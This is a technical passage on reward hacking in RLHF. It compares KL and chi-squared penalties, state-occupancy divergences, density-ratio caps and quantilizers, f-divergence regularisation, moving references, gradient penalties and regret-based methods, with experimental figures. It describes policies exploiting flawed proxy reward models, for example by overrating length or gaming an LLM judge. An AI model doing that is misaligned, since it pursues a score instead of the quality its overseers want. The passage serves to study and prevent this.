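A different argument for chi-squared starts from a definition of reward hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls a reward a proxy if it correlates positively with gold reward over the situations and actions that a base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy ends with less gold reward than the base policy had. This threshold is lenient, since gold reward can fall a long way from its peak before crossing it. In the earlier illustrative curve with α = 1 and β = 0.4, gold reward peaks at 20 nats but doesn't fall back to its starting value until 148 nats, so the decline between those points would not count as hacking.

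Let c be the correlation, and measure both gains in standard deviations under the base policy. Their theorem is

gold gain ≥ (1/c) · [ proxy gain − √( (1 − c²) · χ² ) ]

This is because the standardised proxy equals c times gold reward plus √(1 − c²) times an error that has variance one and is uncorrelated with gold reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error can rise by at most √χ², which raises the average proxy by at most √(1 − c²)·√χ². Any further proxy gain must come from gold reward.

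The guarantee disappears quickly as n grows in best-of-n sampling. With normally distributed proxy scores and a correlation of 0.8 between proxy and gold reward, the proxy gain at n = 10 is 1.54 and chi-squared is 4.3, so gold reward must rise by at least 0.38 standard deviations. At n = 20, where the KL divergence is 2 nats, the guaranteed gain is only 0.05. By n = 22 there is no guaranteed gain, though gold reward may well keep rising.

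Laidlaw and colleagues also argue for measuring the divergence between the states two policies visit, not just the actions they take. One of their test environments simulates a diabetes patient, with a proxy that puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step has nearly the same action probabilities as the base policy, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. An occupancy measure reveals this change because it records how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there.

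In this environment, whether the penalty compared actions alone or states and actions together mattered far more than which divergence it used. With a penalty on actions alone, the true reward was about −74,000 whichever divergence was used, slightly worse than the base policy's −72,600. A penalty on states and actions together raised it to −48,900 with KL and −47,600 with chi-squared.

In single-turn RLHF the state is just the prompt, which the policy can't influence, so the two kinds of penalty coincide and only the divergence differs. With a larger reward model supplying the gold reward, and five seeds for each setting, the results were:

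| Policy | Median gold reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 16.37 | 0 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL penalty, best coefficient | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| Chi-squared penalty, best coefficient | 16.94 | 0.07 |

The 0.13 difference between the two penalties is half the standard deviation of the KL runs, so it is weak evidence that chi-squared gives better policies. Chi-squared's smaller spread between seeds is a more noticeable advantage. The comparison uses the best policies for each penalty and doesn't match them by KL or by proxy reward.

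The case for looking at states is stronger for agents that act over many turns, but doing so takes more computation. Nobody can compute an occupancy measure directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network alongside the policy to distinguish the policy's states and actions from the base policy's, and estimate the divergence from its output. Tracking total KL over an episode instead of the average per step takes less computation, and Cohen and colleagues also recommend this precaution.

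### Capping the density ratio

A stricter constraint caps the density ratio of every response. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, proposed in 2016, is the standard example. It picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of a trusted distribution instead of choosing the highest-scoring action, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as probable as it was in that distribution.

Best-of-n also satisfies such a cap. It can return a response only if that response appears among the n draws, which happens with probability at most n times the response's initial probability. The density ratio therefore never exceeds n, for any reward model.

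A cap on the ratio of each response's probability to its probability under the initial policy also caps the increase in harm. If no response becomes more than 1,000 times as probable, no behaviour does either, and the average of any non-negative measure of harm rises by at most a factor of 1,000. A dangerous answer that starts at one in a million can't exceed one in a thousand, whereas a chi-squared limit of 100 would let it reach one in a hundred. This guarantee doesn't depend on the tails of the reward model's errors, but it does depend on the initial policy, since a behaviour that already occurs 1% of the time could come to occur every time.

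For a given cap, the quantilizer achieves the highest possible proxy reward. With normally distributed scores, sampling from the top 0.1% raises the average score by 3.37 standard deviations, and best-of-1,000 raises it by 3.24. Best-of-n is therefore close to optimal under this constraint, as it is under a KL budget. This comparison does not measure gold reward at equal proxy reward, which neither method can improve by itself.

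The drawback of capping the probability ratio between the policy and the initial policy is that it tightly limits optimisation. KL is an average of log ratios, so it can't exceed the log of the largest ratio. A cap of 1,000 keeps a policy within 6.9 nats, well short of where many RL runs end. A policy at 20 nats must have made some response at least 485 million times as probable as it was under the initial policy.

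A cap is also hard to enforce during RL. The trainer sees the ratios only for sampled responses, and the largest ratio may belong to a response that was never sampled. Limiting the ratio for each token doesn't help much, because the ratios multiply. If each of 200 tokens becomes 1.2 times as probable, the whole response becomes about 7 × 10¹⁵ times as probable. Sampling from the initial policy and selecting among the results enforces the cap automatically, but it requires many draws per answer.

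### The wider family of f-divergences

KL and chi-squared are both f-divergences. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the f-divergence is the average of f(π/π₀) over responses sampled from the initial policy π₀. The function f(z) = z log z gives KL, and f(z) = (z − 1)² gives chi-squared.

*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyses the whole family of f-divergences at once. For a suitable f, the optimal policy again multiplies each initial probability by a factor that depends on the response's reward r. The factor is a function of s = (r − K)/λ, where K is chosen for each prompt so that the probabilities sum to one.

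| Penalty | f(z) | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| KL | z log z | exp(s), up to a constant absorbed into K |
| KL in the opposite direction | −log z | −1/s, with s below zero |
| Jensen–Shannon | z log z − (z + 1) log((z + 1)/2) | eˢ / (2 − eˢ) |
| KL plus chi-squared | z log z + (z − 1)² | the z for which log z + 2z − 1 = s |

The formula requires the derivative of f to be invertible and undefined at z = 0. Total variation and chi-squared alone both fail this condition. With only a chi-squared penalty, the policy can assign some responses a probability of exactly zero, so χPO includes a KL term.

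The paper's main results concern online RLHF, where the trainer keeps collecting comparisons of the current policy's responses. One algorithm adds a bonus to a response's estimated reward when that estimate is uncertain. Its total shortfall from the optimum over T rounds grows like log T. Calculating the bonus takes a lot of computation, so a second algorithm uses the slope of f to guide exploration instead. Its shortfall after T rounds shrinks like 1/T. Both results assume that one of a finite set of candidate reward models is exactly right.

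For the first algorithm, f affects the bound through a constant, which the paper defines as the largest value of 1/(z · f″(z)) over the relevant density ratios z. The constant is 1 for KL and at most 1 for KL plus chi-squared. For KL in the opposite direction, it equals the largest ratio, so it is 1,000 if some response becomes 1,000 times as probable.

That is an argument against the opposite direction, but it doesn't show which penalty gives better policies. The theory measures shortfall on the penalised objective, which is gold reward minus λ times the chosen divergence, so each penalty defines a different objective. A policy can quickly reach the optimum of its own objective and still have less gold reward than a policy trained with another penalty. The results don't compare gold reward at equal KL or equal proxy reward.

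### References that move

Another way to change the constraint is to keep KL and change the policy from which it measures. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, note that PPO with a KL penalty holds the policy near two others at once, the initial policy and the most recent one. As these move apart, fewer policies are close to both. They replace the two restrictions with a weighted sum of KL penalties:

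λ · [ m · KL(π ‖ π₀) + (1 − m) · KL(π ‖ πₜ) ]

Here πₜ is the current policy, and m is a weight between 0 and 1. This equals a single KL penalty towards a mixture proportional to π₀ᵐ · πₜ¹⁻ᵐ. The optimum for one round is that mixture multiplied by exp(A/λ), where the advantage A is a response's reward minus the average reward for its prompt.

If every round reached its optimum and the rewards kept the same scale, the process would settle at π₀ · exp(r/(mλ)), up to normalisation, which is the optimum of an ordinary KL penalty with coefficient mλ. At λ = 0.05 and m = 0.1, values that appear in the paper's experiments, this coefficient is 0.005. In this ideal case, the policy gradually approaches the optimum of a weak KL penalty, so any benefit over using that penalty directly must come from the path that training takes.

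The practical algorithm, DAR, samples responses from the current policy and fine-tunes on them, weighting each by (π₀/πₜ)ᵐ · exp(A/λ), capped at a maximum. It needs no value network and uses about as much compute as other methods that sample during training. On summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with DAR beat the initial policy 92.4% of the time on average, compared with 85.2% for GRPO and 78.8% for PPO. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model supplied the training reward and GPT-4-Turbo judged the results, so the win rates are a reasonably independent measure of gold reward. DAR's advantage was smaller in a more standard test with a reward model trained on human preferences, where it won 54.2% of comparisons with the initial policy and the next best method won 52.3%.

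He and colleagues also present a reward–KL frontier on which DAR does best, but the horizontal axis is not the same for all methods. For DAR it shows the divergence from the mixture, which moves with the policy. At m = 0.1, a policy 50 nats from the initial one can be at most about 5 nats from a mixture containing its own latest copy. The vertical axis appears to show the proxy reward used in training. The figure therefore can't show whether gold reward improved at equal drift.

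The mixture still has to include the initial policy. With m = 0, responses became needlessly long, and 8% of them never ended properly.

Resetting the reference now and then is a simpler version of the same idea. Ackermann and colleagues compared it with a tuned, fixed KL penalty on Reddit summaries, using a separate reward model as the gold judge. Resets raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and from 54.1% to 70.2% for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They made no difference for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model (82.5% and 82.0%). In the earlier plot, where resets beat every fixed coefficient, KL is measured from the *initial* policy, so the advantage for the smaller Pythia model holds at equal drift. On general instructions, however, resets were no better than a KL penalty at two of three model sizes. They also require many more training steps,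 because they help only if training continues for a while after the reward has levelled off.

### Penalising the gradient

Ackermann and colleagues argue that resets help because, after the reward levels off, the gradient of the average reward shrinks and the reward model becomes more accurate on the current policy's responses. They therefore tried penalising the squared size of the gradient directly, without a KL penalty.

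Penalising the gradient steers training away from sharp peaks in proxy reward. At a sharp peak, small changes to the model's parameters lose a lot of reward, and very similar responses can get very different scores. If true quality varies smoothly between similar responses, some of those scores must be wrong. Such errors should be rarer in flatter regions.

The proof covers policies with continuous actions and normally distributed noise, not language models, for which it is unclear how to define the distance between two responses. It also does not rule out broad errors. For instance, a reward model that overrates length everywhere might have no sharp peak to avoid.

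The method computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again on the same responses, and uses the difference between the two gradients. In one mathematics experiment, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. Generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the whole step became about 1% slower.

| Task and model | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
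|---|---|---|
| General instructions, 0.5 billion parameters | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| General instructions, 1.5 billion | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| General instructions, 3 billion | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| School mathematics with a language model as judge, 1.5 billion | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The first three rows are win rates against reference responses, and the last is true accuracy. The gradient penalty consistently led to better policies, but the tuned runs were not matched on KL or proxy reward, so the results don't show that it got more gold reward from the same drift. In the mathematics runs without any penalty, the gradient also grew as the policy began to exploit the judge. The gradient's size is therefore a warning sign that is easy to log alongside KL, although it could miss a broad error.

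### The reward model keeps its errors

Whatever the choice of f, a divergence penalty restricts the optimisation of a faulty proxy without changing the proxy. Wang and colleagues make this objection in their 2026 work on distributionally robust regret, and add that such constraints may also suppress real improvements.

The formula for f-divergences makes the objection precise. For every penalty in the table of factors, the factor rises with proxy reward. If the reward model wrongly scores response B above response A, the optimal policy raises B's probability relative to A's, whatever f and λ are. In the example of the overrated rare response, the mixed chi-squared penalty at λ = 0.05 performed very well but still made the worthless response ten times as probable as before.

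Their own method, which minimises worst-case regret, changes the reward signal instead. Suppose two responses score 1.0 and 0.9 and all others score 0. With an allowance for error of 0.1, the method puts all its probability on the first. With an allowance of 1, it puts 55% on the first and 45% on the second, since an error that large could easily reverse their order.

The more common approach of maximising worst-case *reward* reached a peak gold reward of 0.79 in their tests, below that of ordinary PPO. The researchers attribute this to excessive pessimism, because the approach can ignore the proxy's ranking altogether. The regret method had the highest peak, but peak scores don't show whether its gold reward was higher at equal KL.

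Hedging doesn't correct the reward model's errors either. In the example, the method still favours the response with the higher score, even if the other is better. Finding out which scores are wrong requires new information, such as human comparisons of the current policy's responses.

### What KL keeps in its favour

KL is much easier to measure than chi-squared on long text. Suppose a response consists of 200 independent choices between two tokens, and training has moved each choice from 0.5/0.5 to 0.66/0.34. Each token adds 0.052 nats to the KL, for a total of 10.4. For chi-squared, 1 + χ² multiplies across tokens, so 0.10 per token becomes about 290 million for the response. If the response doubles in length, KL doubles to 20.8 nats, while chi-squared is roughly squared.

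Chi-squared also takes far more samples to estimate than KL. In this example, estimating KL to within 10% (one standard error) takes about 18 responses, while estimating chi-squared by averaging density ratios takes about 200 million, because rare responses with enormous ratios dominate the average. A smaller sample will usually give a value far too low, with no sign of the error. Adding up per-token chi-squared values avoids this problem, but the sum no longer bounds the reward model's error on whole responses.

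KL also has the simplest optimum, because each prompt's normalizing constant cancels from the odds of one response against another. With KL plus chi-squared, computing the optimal policy requires solving for the constant numerically at every prompt. Repeated KL penalties also combine into a single penalty. If each of five rounds reaches its optimum with coefficient λ and then resets the reference to the new policy, the result is the optimum for one penalty with coefficient λ/5. Researchers can therefore predict where training with a moving reference should end up and notice when it ends somewhere else.

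A trainer can keep these advantages and still watch for what KL misses by recording the largest log ratios in each batch. This adds almost no computation, because the KL estimate already uses the log ratio of each sampled response. Any responses with log ratios far above the rest are worth reading, since chi-squared or a cap would penalise them most. This check misses any behaviour that the policy produces too rarely to appear in the batch.
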